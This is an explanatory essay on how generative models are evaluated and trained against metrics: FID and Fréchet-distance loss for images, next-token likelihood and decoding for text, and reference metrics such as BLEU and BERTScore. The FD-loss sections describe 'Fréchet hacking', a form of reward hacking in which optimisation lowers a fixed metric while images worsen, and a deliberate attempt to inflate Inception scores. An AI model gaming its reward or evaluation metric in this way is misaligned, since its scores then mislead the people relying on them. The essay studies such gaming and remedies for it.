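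The covariance matrix records how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For an embedding with a single number, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the real values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. In general, the formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians with the means and covariances of the real and generated embeddings.

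The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses embeddings from Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. Each image's embedding consists of 2,048 numbers. Researchers usually compare the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of the training set.

Because the formula uses only means and covariances, very different distributions can have a distance of zero. Suppose the real data are +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a generator draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero. Yet a discriminator could tell the two sets apart perfectly, because the generator almost never outputs exactly +1 or −1. In fact, 38% of its outputs fall within 0.5 of zero, where there are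 no real data.

One can exploit the same gap with images. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes 512 images whose pixels an optimiser adjusted to match the required means and covariances. The images look like noise, but their FID of 24.7 was better than that of the comparison set. Their score on another metric, ZID, was much worse than that of held-out real images.

Critics also object to the Inception features. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises some of this work. In 2023, Stein and colleagues found that FID rates diffusion models lower than human viewers do on a dataset of faces, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed that FID depends on how closely the generated images match the mix of ImageNet classes, which can make the score misleading on a dataset of faces.

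Choosing settings by FID can therefore make images worse. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) varied guidance, a sampling setting that pushes each image to fit its class or prompt more closely. For a generator called MeanFlow, the guidance setting that gave the lowest FID also lowered PickScore, which predicts human preferences. Some of MeanFlow's faces were visibly distorted even though its FID was as low as 3.85.

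### Training directly on the distance

Every term in the Fréchet distance is differentiable, but for years researchers used it almost entirely for evaluation. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, attribute this to sample size. The Inception covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A training batch of 1,024 images can vary in at most 1,023 independent directions, so at least half of the 2,048 directions in feature space would appear to have no variation. A reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, typically 50,000, and few developers could pass gradients through that many at every training step.

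The FD-loss method estimates the statistics from many images but passes gradients through only a few. One version keeps a queue of embeddings from recently generated images. At each step, embeddings from a new batch replace the oldest ones, and the loss compares the whole queue's statistics with those of real images. Gradients pass only through the new batch.

The other version needs no queue, because it keeps running averages of the embeddings and of their products. For the mean, the update is

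$$\mu_t = \beta\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

With $\beta = 0.999$, each new batch contributes a thousandth of the estimate, and the contributions of older batches fade gradually.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on a small generator that makes an image in one step and starts with an FID of 3.31. Using each batch alone worsened the FID to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89, and the running average lowered it to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 lowered it only to 1.22, because many of its embeddings came from outdated versions of the generator.

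The best generators reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68, because FID compares them with the training set and the two sets differ slightly. FD-loss trains the generator directly to match the training set's mean and covariance, so a generator can match them more closely than a new set of photographs does. A score of 0.72 therefore does not mean that the generated images are more realistic than photographs.

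FD-loss also turned slow generators into fast ones. JiT-L, a diffusion-style model, normally takes 50 steps, which require 200 runs of the network. When it generates an image in one step, its FID is 292. Training with squared error makes its predictions from pure noise blurry averages. A set of such averages has far too little variance, which the covariance term penalises. After tuning with FD-loss in the Inception space, the same network had an FID of 0.77 in a single step. The tuning used only the mean and covariance of the real images, not the individual images.

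### Better images with a worse FID

The Fréchet distance can also be computed on features from networks other than Inception. Yang and colleagues also tuned the small generator using embeddings from newer networks such as DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images without labels, and SigLIP2, which learned to match images with captions.

Raw distances differ by orders of magnitude between feature spaces. To make them comparable, Yang and colleagues divided the distance of the generated images, $G$, from the training set, $T$, by the distance of the validation photographs, $V$, from the same training set:

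$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{FD}(G,T)}{\text{FD}(V,T)}$$

Real validation photographs score 1 by definition, and a ratio of 2 means that the generated images are twice as far from the training set as those photographs are. The six-space ratio is the average of this ratio over Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP (another network trained on images and captions).

| Feature space used for tuning | FID | Six-space ratio |
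|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Tuning on any of the three newer networks alone worsened the FID but improved the six-space ratio. Yang and colleagues compared samples by eye and found that objects generated by these models had better structure than those from the Inception-tuned model, which had by far the lowest FID of the single-space models.

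The 17 participants in their human study, who cast 2,929 votes on pairs of image grids, preferred generators tuned on the three-space combination to the same generators before tuning, but preferred real photographs to the best generator's images. The study did not compare Inception tuning with tuning on a newer network, so it did not test the finding that a model with a worse FID looks better. That finding rests on the researchers' own inspection and on the six-space ratio.

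The best six-space ratio at this image size was 1.89, from a larger generator tuned on the three-space combination. Its FID was 0.77, and the generators with an FID of 0.72 had ratios between 4.86 and 10.18. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 3.04. But the average of 1.89 hides wide differences:

| Feature space | Used in tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Yes | 0.35 |
| Inception | Yes | 0.46 |
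| ConvNeXt | No | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | No | 1.74 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 2.46 |
| CLIP | No | 5.77 |

In three spaces the generated images are closer to the training set than real photographs are, while CLIP alone accounts for half of the total. The average over the spaces used in tuning is 1.09. Over the other spaces, the average fell from 6.09 before tuning to 2.69 after, so much of the improvement carried over to networks that were not used in the loss.

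Yang and colleagues also tried to game the older metrics by raising the learning rate a hundredfold and optimising Inception-based scores. These included the Inception Score, which rises when the Inception classifier is confident about each image and its predictions cover many classes. The resulting model had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and its six-space ratio rose to 50.66.

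### Exploiting fixed features, and an adaptive remedy

Ordinary training can have a milder version of the same effect. Gao and colleagues call it Fréchet hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the distance falls in the feature space used for training while the images get worse or stop improving. They demonstrated the weakness by freezing a generator and training a single noise pattern, added to all of its images, solely to minimize Inception FID. The pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 even though it was plainly visible.

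They then tracked a small JiT generator during FD-loss training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%.

Their remedy, AdvFD, keeps the fixed SigLIP, Inception and MAE terms and adds a feature network that trains against the generator, as in a GAN. In one step, the generator changes to reduce the Fréchet distance in all of these feature spaces. In the other, the added network changes its features to increase the distance between real and generated images, which exposes differences that the fixed networks miss. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, which scores each image, this network changes the space in which the Fréchet formula compares the two sets.

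The added network could cheat, because multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies the distance by 100 without revealing any new difference. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features. If $\psi(x)$ is the raw embedding of an image, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the real embeddings, the whitened version is

$$\bar\psi(x) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\psi(x)-\mu)$$

After whitening, the real features always have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, so inflating them has no effect. Without whitening, training broke down and the small generator ended with an FID of 10.69.

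The next table compares FD-loss on the three-space combination with AdvFD. Its last column averages the ratio over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which neither method used in training.

| Generator and method | FID | Six-space ratio | Ratio in unused spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small JiT, FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| Small JiT, AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| Largest pMF, FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
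| Largest pMF, AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

AdvFD improved every score, though much less for the generator already the best. The added network worked best when it started as a copy of Inception, the network that the noise pattern had fooled. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness comes from keeping features fixed, not from Inception's design.

A control experiment partly supports them. Freezing the added copy of Inception raised the small JiT's six-space ratio to 11.02, so the benefit did come from letting the features change. But the frozen copy computes the same features as the original, so this does not show that adding a different fixed network would fail. In another control, running FD-loss for longer, to match AdvFD's running time, raised FID from 1.00 to 1.71. Inception was one of the training targets, so the worse score looks more like training going wrong than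 like successful exploitation.

### What the distance measures

A poor FID may also reflect a real difference between two sets that has little to do with quality. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, break the distance into parts to see what it reflects. The Fréchet distance is the average squared length of the moves that turn one Gaussian into the other, with the moves chosen to make that average as small as possible. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a move is the sum of its squared components along perpendicular directions, so the distance splits exactly into one contribution per direction.

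Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with photographs from COCO as the real set. With more sampling steps, the model's images score better on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but worse on FID. At 50 steps, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the distance, and the next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

To interpret the main direction, they used CLIP to sort COCO photographs by 24 concepts, such as brightness and depth of field, and checked which concepts aligned with it. The best match was simplicity of composition. COCO photographs tend to show cluttered scenes with several objects, while the generated images tend to have a single clear subject. As the number of steps rose from 15 to 50, the generated images became even simpler, and this direction accounted for two thirds of the increase in FID.

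The name is approximate, since the concepts reproduce the direction with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. Even so, the result helps explain the conflict between the two scores. Whether the drift towards simple images counts as an error depends on what people want from the model. It matters to someone who needs realistic street scenes, but hardly at all to someone who wants a portrait of their dog.

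The effect persisted with DINOv2 features, where the main direction again corresponded to simple composition and accounted for 14% of the distance. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) also traces conflicts between FID and image quality to the choice of real images, and finds the same effect with DINOv2 features and with a different distance formula.

For some defects, though, the distance depends heavily on which features are used. The video version of FID is known to respond weakly to flicker. Lee and Kim distorted real clips with motion blur that changed from frame to frame, then measured how much of the distance lay along the main direction for appearance and the main direction for flicker. With features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, the shares were 33% for appearance and 2% for flicker. With features from VideoMAE-v2, which learned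 from unlabelled video, they were 6% and 47%.

### Whether more feature spaces solve the problem

In the example with real data at +1 and −1, the normal generator matched the mean and variance of $x$ perfectly. Adding $x^2$ as a second feature reveals the difference, because $x^2$ is always 1 for the real data but has mean 1 and variance 2 for the generator. The distance in this feature is $(0-\sqrt{2})^2 = 2$, and only the real distribution now scores zero on both features. Photographs are far harder to specify this way, because any fixed list of networks supplies a finite set of means and covariances, and images can differ in many ways that leave all of them unchanged. Adding networks makes some of these differences detectable, but an optimiser can still find others.

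Tuning on several feature spaces substantially reduces blind spots. For Yang and colleagues' small generator, tuning on Inception alone lowered the CLIP ratio only from 23.30 to 21.07, while tuning on three spaces, none of them CLIP, lowered it to 9.81. A network kept out of training, as CLIP was here, is a useful check. Adding it to the loss may improve the generator further, but its score is then no longer independent evidence.

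In all six spaces, the Fréchet distance also compares only means and covariances. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) warns that a loss based on these two moments can stop improving while the images are still flawed, and treats the choice of distance formula as separate from the choice of features. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) compares the single Gaussian with mixtures of several Gaussians and with direct comparison of samples. For instance, a mixture of two narrow Gaussians could represent data at +1 and −1.

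Adding more networks will not help if the loss pools all images together. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) notes that FD-loss matches the overall distribution, not the distribution for each class or prompt. A generator that drew perfect dogs when asked for cats and perfect cats when asked for dogs would get the same score as one that drew the requested animal. *Unifying Distributional Training* addresses this for text prompts by joining each image's features to those of its text, so that the covariance also reflects which images go with which text.

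The choice of reference images matters as much as the choice of features. When Yang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium towards three million web photographs, its images became more photographic, but when they used 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o, its images took on that style instead.

Developers are already using FD-loss as a finishing step. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies it in the SigLIP, Inception and MAE spaces at once, and *RepFlow* (2026) uses features that its own generator learned.

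*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (Marshall, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests generated images without relying on a Fréchet score. The researchers generated liver scans, used them to help train networks that outline tumours, and tested those networks on real scans. They scored the outlines by their overlap with the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match. Networks trained with scans from a generator without FD-loss scored 46.9. Tuning the generator with FD-loss on Inception features lowered the score to 44.5, while tuning it on features from MedDINOv3, a network trained on abdominal scans, raised the score to 52.3.

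The size of that gain is less certain than its direction. The real scans came from only 15 patients, and the researchers appear to have chosen MedDINOv3 based on the same test. For brain scans, FD-loss with the best features improved on untuned synthetic images, but rotating, stretching and otherwise altering the real scans gave slightly better overlap.

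## Next-token likelihood for text

A language model assigns an explicit probability to every possible text. Developers can therefore train it directly on likelihood, the probability it gives to texts people wrote, rather than relying on samples as they do to compare sets of images.

### The loss and the divergence it minimises

A language model $Q$ predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the next-token cross-entropy loss is

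$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = -\ln Q(x)$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the text has probability 0.04 and the loss is 3.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is 2.92 here. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

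Averaging over the distribution of human text, $P$, splits the loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\ln Q(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\ln P(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

The expected next-token loss is the entropy of human text plus the KL divergence from human text to the model. The entropy measures how unpredictable people's writing is. Training cannot change it, so lowering the loss means lowering the KL divergence.

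The loss is averaged over texts that people write, so the model's other possible outputs affect it only by taking probability away from those texts. Suppose people end a certain story in two ways, A and B, equally often.

| Model | Ending A | Ending B | Nonsense | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both endings, some nonsense | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Both endings, mostly drowned out | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
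| Almost always A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.61 |

A reader who saw one ending from each model would choose the last model, but it has by far the worst loss. If it never produced ending B, its loss would be infinite.

*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows the same preference by fitting a single Gaussian to data with several clusters. Minimising this KL divergence stretches the Gaussian over all the clusters and the empty space between them. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GANs approximate, fits the Gaussian well to one cluster and leaves out the rest.

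### A model that outputs noise 99% of the time

Theis and colleagues also present an argument by van den Oord and Dambre that takes this tolerance to its limit. Take a good model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that produces noise. For each sample, a combined model uses $p$ with probability 0.01 and $q$ with probability 0.99. Its loss on a human text $x$ is

$$-\ln[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)] \le -\ln[0.01\,p(x)] = -\ln p(x) + \ln 100$$

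The combined model therefore loses at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, per text. For a 1,000-token text, that is less than 0.005 nats per token. If the original model had a perplexity of 12.38 on human text, the combined model's would be at most 12.44, even though 99 of every 100 of its samples would be noise.

The added error is small because it occurs only at the start of a text. Suppose the noise picks tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000. After two typical human tokens, the odds that the text came from $p$ rather than $q$ exceed 100,000 to one, so from then on the combined model predicts almost exactly as $p$ does. It would therefore also continue a human prompt sensibly. Theis and colleagues make this point about filling in missing pixels and classifying images, where the combined model would work nearly as well as $p$ alone.

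A prompt does not prevent noise that is spread throughout the text. Suppose a model picks a random token 1% of the time and otherwise samples from $p$. This adds at most 0.01 nats per token to the loss, but a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten random tokens, and only one answer in 23,000 would contain none.

### Good samples with a poor likelihood

Conversely, suppose a model stores a million published articles and returns one at random. Every sample reads well, but the model gives zero probability to any new article, so its loss on unseen text is infinite. Theis and colleagues describe a similar model for images, a lookup table of training images with imperceptible noise added.

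A model's likelihood and its samples guarantee little about each other. Mixing the lookup table with a good model, in the proportions 99 to 1, avoids the infinite loss. The mixture's loss is at most 4.61 nats per text higher than the good model's, yet 99% of its samples are copies of published work.

These are constructed models, and likelihood can still track quality among models trained in similar ways. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with higher likelihood were better at fooling people with small image patches. All those models were trained to minimise KL divergence, and Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold for other objectives.

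### Why the most probable text is often bad

A trained language model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to its probability.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They generated 5,000 passages with each method and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

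| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, $p=0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The model assigned far higher probability to text from greedy decoding and beam search than to human writing, so a more thorough search would not have helped. Text from pure sampling, by contrast, was rarely repetitive but often incoherent, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together held enough probability to appear regularly.

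The most probable sequence can be untypical. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) makes a similar argument about text, finding that high-quality text tends to have a log-probability close to the average for the model's distribution, well below the maximum.

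Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious and so regularly choose words that are hard to predict. They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again, so loops are hard to escape.

Whether high probability goes with high quality also depends on the task. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compared five tasks and found that the two went together in translation and summarisation, where the source text narrows the choice of good outputs. On an eight-point scale, people gave summaries from beam search 5.2 and summaries from pure sampling 1.8. For stories, beam search and greedy decoding fell into loops in at least 88% of cases. Even in translation, earlier work cited in the paper found that the most probable output is often an empty string.

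### Adding quality requirements outside the loss

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which leaves the trained model unchanged and removes unlikely tokens during decoding. At each step:

1. Rank the possible next tokens by probability.
2. Keep the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$.
3. Rescale the probabilities of that group so that they add up to 1, and draw the next token from it.

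If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 and the threshold is 0.9, the group contains the first three tokens, with rescaled probabilities of 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The group shrinks to one or two tokens when the next word is obvious and grows to hundreds when many words would fit. Top-k sampling, an older method, always keeps the same number of tokens, which can be too many or too few, depending on the context.

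Nucleus sampling has infinite loss on human text because it gives zero probability to every token it removes, and people sometimes write those tokens. Holtzman and colleagues ran into this problem with a score that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling scored close to zero, although people favoured its text. After they mixed 10% of the original distribution back in, it scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for pure sampling.

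### Adding quality requirements inside the loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that decoding fixes leave the underlying probabilities wrong. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and found that 43% of the word sequences in its greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. When the model predicted a single word after a human passage, its top prediction had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word.

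Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to a set $C$ of unwanted tokens:

$$L_t = -\ln Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha\sum_{c\in C}\ln\left(1-Q(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token with probability 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum, whereas one with probability 0.9 adds 2.30. In the token-level version, $C$ contains every earlier word in the passage except the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model writes its own continuations and the loss penalises words that belong to repeated runs.

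The table gives results on test articles, where repetition means the share of four-word runs that had already occurred in the same greedy continuation.

| Training | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 25.64 | 44.2% |
| Token-level penalty | 26.91 | 28.3% |
| Sequence-level penalty | 25.42 | 13.7% |
| Both penalties | 26.72 | 5.8% |
| Human text | – | 0.6% |

The sequence-level penalty cut repetition by more than two thirds but barely changed perplexity, so a developer who watched only perplexity would have missed the improvement. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons. When the original used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the model with both penalties in only 59%, which was not statistically significant, although a smaller group of language researchers preferred it in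 83%.

The penalty addresses repetition and the overuse of common words because its designers chose to target those faults. It would not prevent false claims or stories with no ending.

### Exposure bias

During training, a language model predicts each token from a prefix that a person wrote. During generation, the prefix also contains the model's own earlier tokens. Exposure bias is the mismatch between the two. If a model writing a biography gets the year of birth wrong, it generates every later sentence from a prefix that contains the error. In training, the prefix would have contained the correct year, so the model was not trained to recover from its own mistakes.

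Exposure bias does not explain every fault in generated text. The training loss penalizes nonsense only lightly because of the direction of the KL divergence, and greedy decoding produces bland text because it seeks the most probable text. Exposure bias can make both problems worse. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that pure sampling produces odd tokens, and that the model then struggles to return to normal text with those tokens in its context. The sequence-level penalty of Welleck and colleagues reduces the mismatch between training and generation by training on the model's own continuations, as reinforcement learning also does.

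### Loops in reasoning models

Most of the evidence on degeneration comes from GPT-2-era models, and larger models with better training data loop much less. But *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that looping had returned in open models that write long chains of reasoning. A response counted as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%.

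Part of the explanation is how likelihood handles uncertainty. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the smaller model cannot distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones, it minimizes loss by giving each of the five steps a probability of 14% and the restatement 30%. Greedy decoding then restates the fact every time, even though the correct step usually came next in the training data. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this kind of loop in small networks trained to find paths through a graph.

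The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Zero gives greedy decoding, and one leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that model providers usually recommend values from 0.6 to 1, partly to avoid loops. In the example, a temperature of one lets the model escape eventually, but it takes the correct step only 14% of the time. Similarly, Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models still wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, and they call temperature a stopgap.

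### Predictability and quality after post-training

Chatbots go through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with training on human preferences or checkable rewards. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how post-training changes short stories written by two families of seven-billion-parameter models. They scored each family's stories with a base model from the other family. Post-training made the stories 7–9% less surprising per token in one family and 24–25% less in the other.

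More predictable writing is not necessarily closer to human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same human passages, and found that the post-trained continuations shared less exact wording with a large collection of human text. Greedy decoding is an extreme case, producing text that is highly predictable and quite unlike what people write.

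More predictable text is not necessarily better. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, proved that among large sets of outputs from one preference-trained model, those with a higher average reward tend to have a lower average log-likelihood under the model as it was before that training. In the idealised form of this training, the new log-probability of a text equals its old log-probability plus a multiple of its reward, minus a constant. The average new log-probability hardly varies between large samples, so if the average reward is higher, the average old log-probability must be lower. Tan and colleagues also observed the trade-off in openly available models. The result concerns reward scores, which are a proxy for human judgement.

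Post-training can also reduce variety while improving individual outputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 released at successive stages of training. For creative writing, the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet a language model judge rated the post-trained stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Judging stories one at a time cannot detect this loss of variety, which would raise cross-entropy on human text.

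Supervised fine-tuning, which uses next-token cross-entropy, can cause the largest loss of diversity. In the version of Olmo 3 trained to reason, this stage removed 62% of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks, and preference training removed another 4%. The fine-tuning data came from only two other models. When the developers fine-tuned the resulting model again on more varied sources, it regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore point to the data as the cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the dataset. For preference training, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss to the objective's KL term, which favours majority preferences.

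Some narrowing is desirable, because wrong answers also count as variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone, to separate the removal of errors from the loss of varied correct answers. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the lost diversity remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained.

### What likelihood does well in pretraining

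Pretraining, the first and largest stage, still relies on next-token prediction. Any text can serve as training data without human ratings, and every token provides a usable gradient. Measuring the loss on held-out text reveals pure memorisation, which can be hard to see in samples. The loss also severely penalises giving very low probability to text that occurs, which pushes the model to learn rare facts and styles along with common ones.

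This breadth matters because later stages can only reward good answers that the model sometimes produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it with a quantity called the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim P}\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} \ge N\right]$$

For a given prompt, this metric is the share of responses in the data whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of $N$ or more, so lower is better. If the data contain enough good responses, a low value is provably necessary and sufficient for success when a system draws about $N$ responses and a checker picks the best.

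The model that outputs noise 99% of the time does well on this measure. If its good component matches the data, it never underestimates a response's probability by more than a factor of 100. A single response is almost always useless, but a batch of 500 contains at least one good response 99.3% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues found a milder version of this on school mathematics problems. On a typical attempt, the Olmo 3 base model answered 56% of the problems correctly and the post-trained reasoning model answered 93%. With 16 attempts, every model found a correct answer to at least 94% of the problems.

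Cross-entropy is an imperfect guide to coverage. The KL divergence averages $\ln(P/Q)$, and small errors add up in long texts, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can achieve good coverage even when this total is large. But in their experiments on a graph task, coverage sometimes worsened while the KL divergence kept falling, so the model with the lowest loss was not always the best to train further.

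Good coverage is useful only if there is a way to identify the good responses. The model's own probabilities are a poor way to do this for open-ended writing, because ranking by them would put GPT-2's repetitive passages, which have a perplexity of about 1.5, above nearly everything people wrote.

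## Scoring a text against a reference

Another way to judge a finished text is to compare it with one that a person wrote. Researchers first used metrics of this kind to evaluate translation and summarisation, and later used them as training rewards. Unlike next-token cross-entropy, these metrics score the text that the model produces.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, a translation metric that dates from 2002, measures how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of $n$ words) also appear in the reference:

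$$\text{BLEU} = BP\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that match, and $N$ is usually 4. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word does not raise the score. The brevity penalty $BP$ lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. It multiplies the score of a candidate half as long by 0.37.

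ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which choosing by word overlap gives the wrong sentence. The reference is "people like foreign cars", and the first two candidates in the table come from that paper. BLEU here uses $N = 2$ because no candidate shares a run of three words with the reference.

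| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| people dislike foreign cars | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| cars foreign like people | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The sentence about visiting places shares two of its five words and one of its four word pairs with the reference, so its BLEU is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.25} = 0.32$. The faithful paraphrase shares only "cars" and scores zero. The sentence that contradicts the reference scores higher than both.

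BLEU can still rank whole translation systems, presumably because many of its errors cancel out over thousands of sentences. On data from a 2018 competition, Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU's correlation with human scores of the systems was at least 0.97 for six of the seven languages translated into English. But a training reward has to score one text at a time, and BLEU does much worse at that.

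### Learning what counts as similar

BERTScore compares embeddings instead of exact words. A pretrained network called BERT gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. For each of the $|x|$ tokens in the reference, the metric finds the most similar token in the candidate and averages the results:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$$

The vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ are token embeddings of length 1 from the reference and the candidate. If "consumers" has a similarity of 0.80 to "people", "prefer" 0.90 to "like", "imported" 0.85 to "foreign", and the two uses of "cars" 1.00, the paraphrase scores their average, 0.89. The full metric also matches candidate tokens to the reference and combines the two averages. A contradiction may still score well, because "like" and "dislike" occur in similar contexts and can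 have similar embeddings.

In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained a network to make the whole comparison. BERT reads the reference and the candidate together, and a final layer predicts the rating a person would give. Only a few thousand human ratings were available in some years, so they first trained the network on 6.5 million copies of Wikipedia sentences, altered by filling in blanked-out words, translating into another language and back, and deleting words at random. For each sentence and its altered copy, the network learned to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU and BERTScore, and whether one contradicted the other. They then trained it on the human ratings.

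Sellam and colleagues tested BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT on single sentences translated into English in 2017. They report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that a metric ranks as people do minus the share that it ranks the opposite way. BLEU scored 0.32, BERTScore 0.58 and BLEURT 0.625. If ties are ignored, these scores mean that the metrics agreed with people on about 66%, 79% and 81% of pairs. They also warn that a metric trained on output from older, weaker systems may fail to distinguish between the best new ones. Reinforcement learning creates the same problem because the policy's outputs change throughout training.

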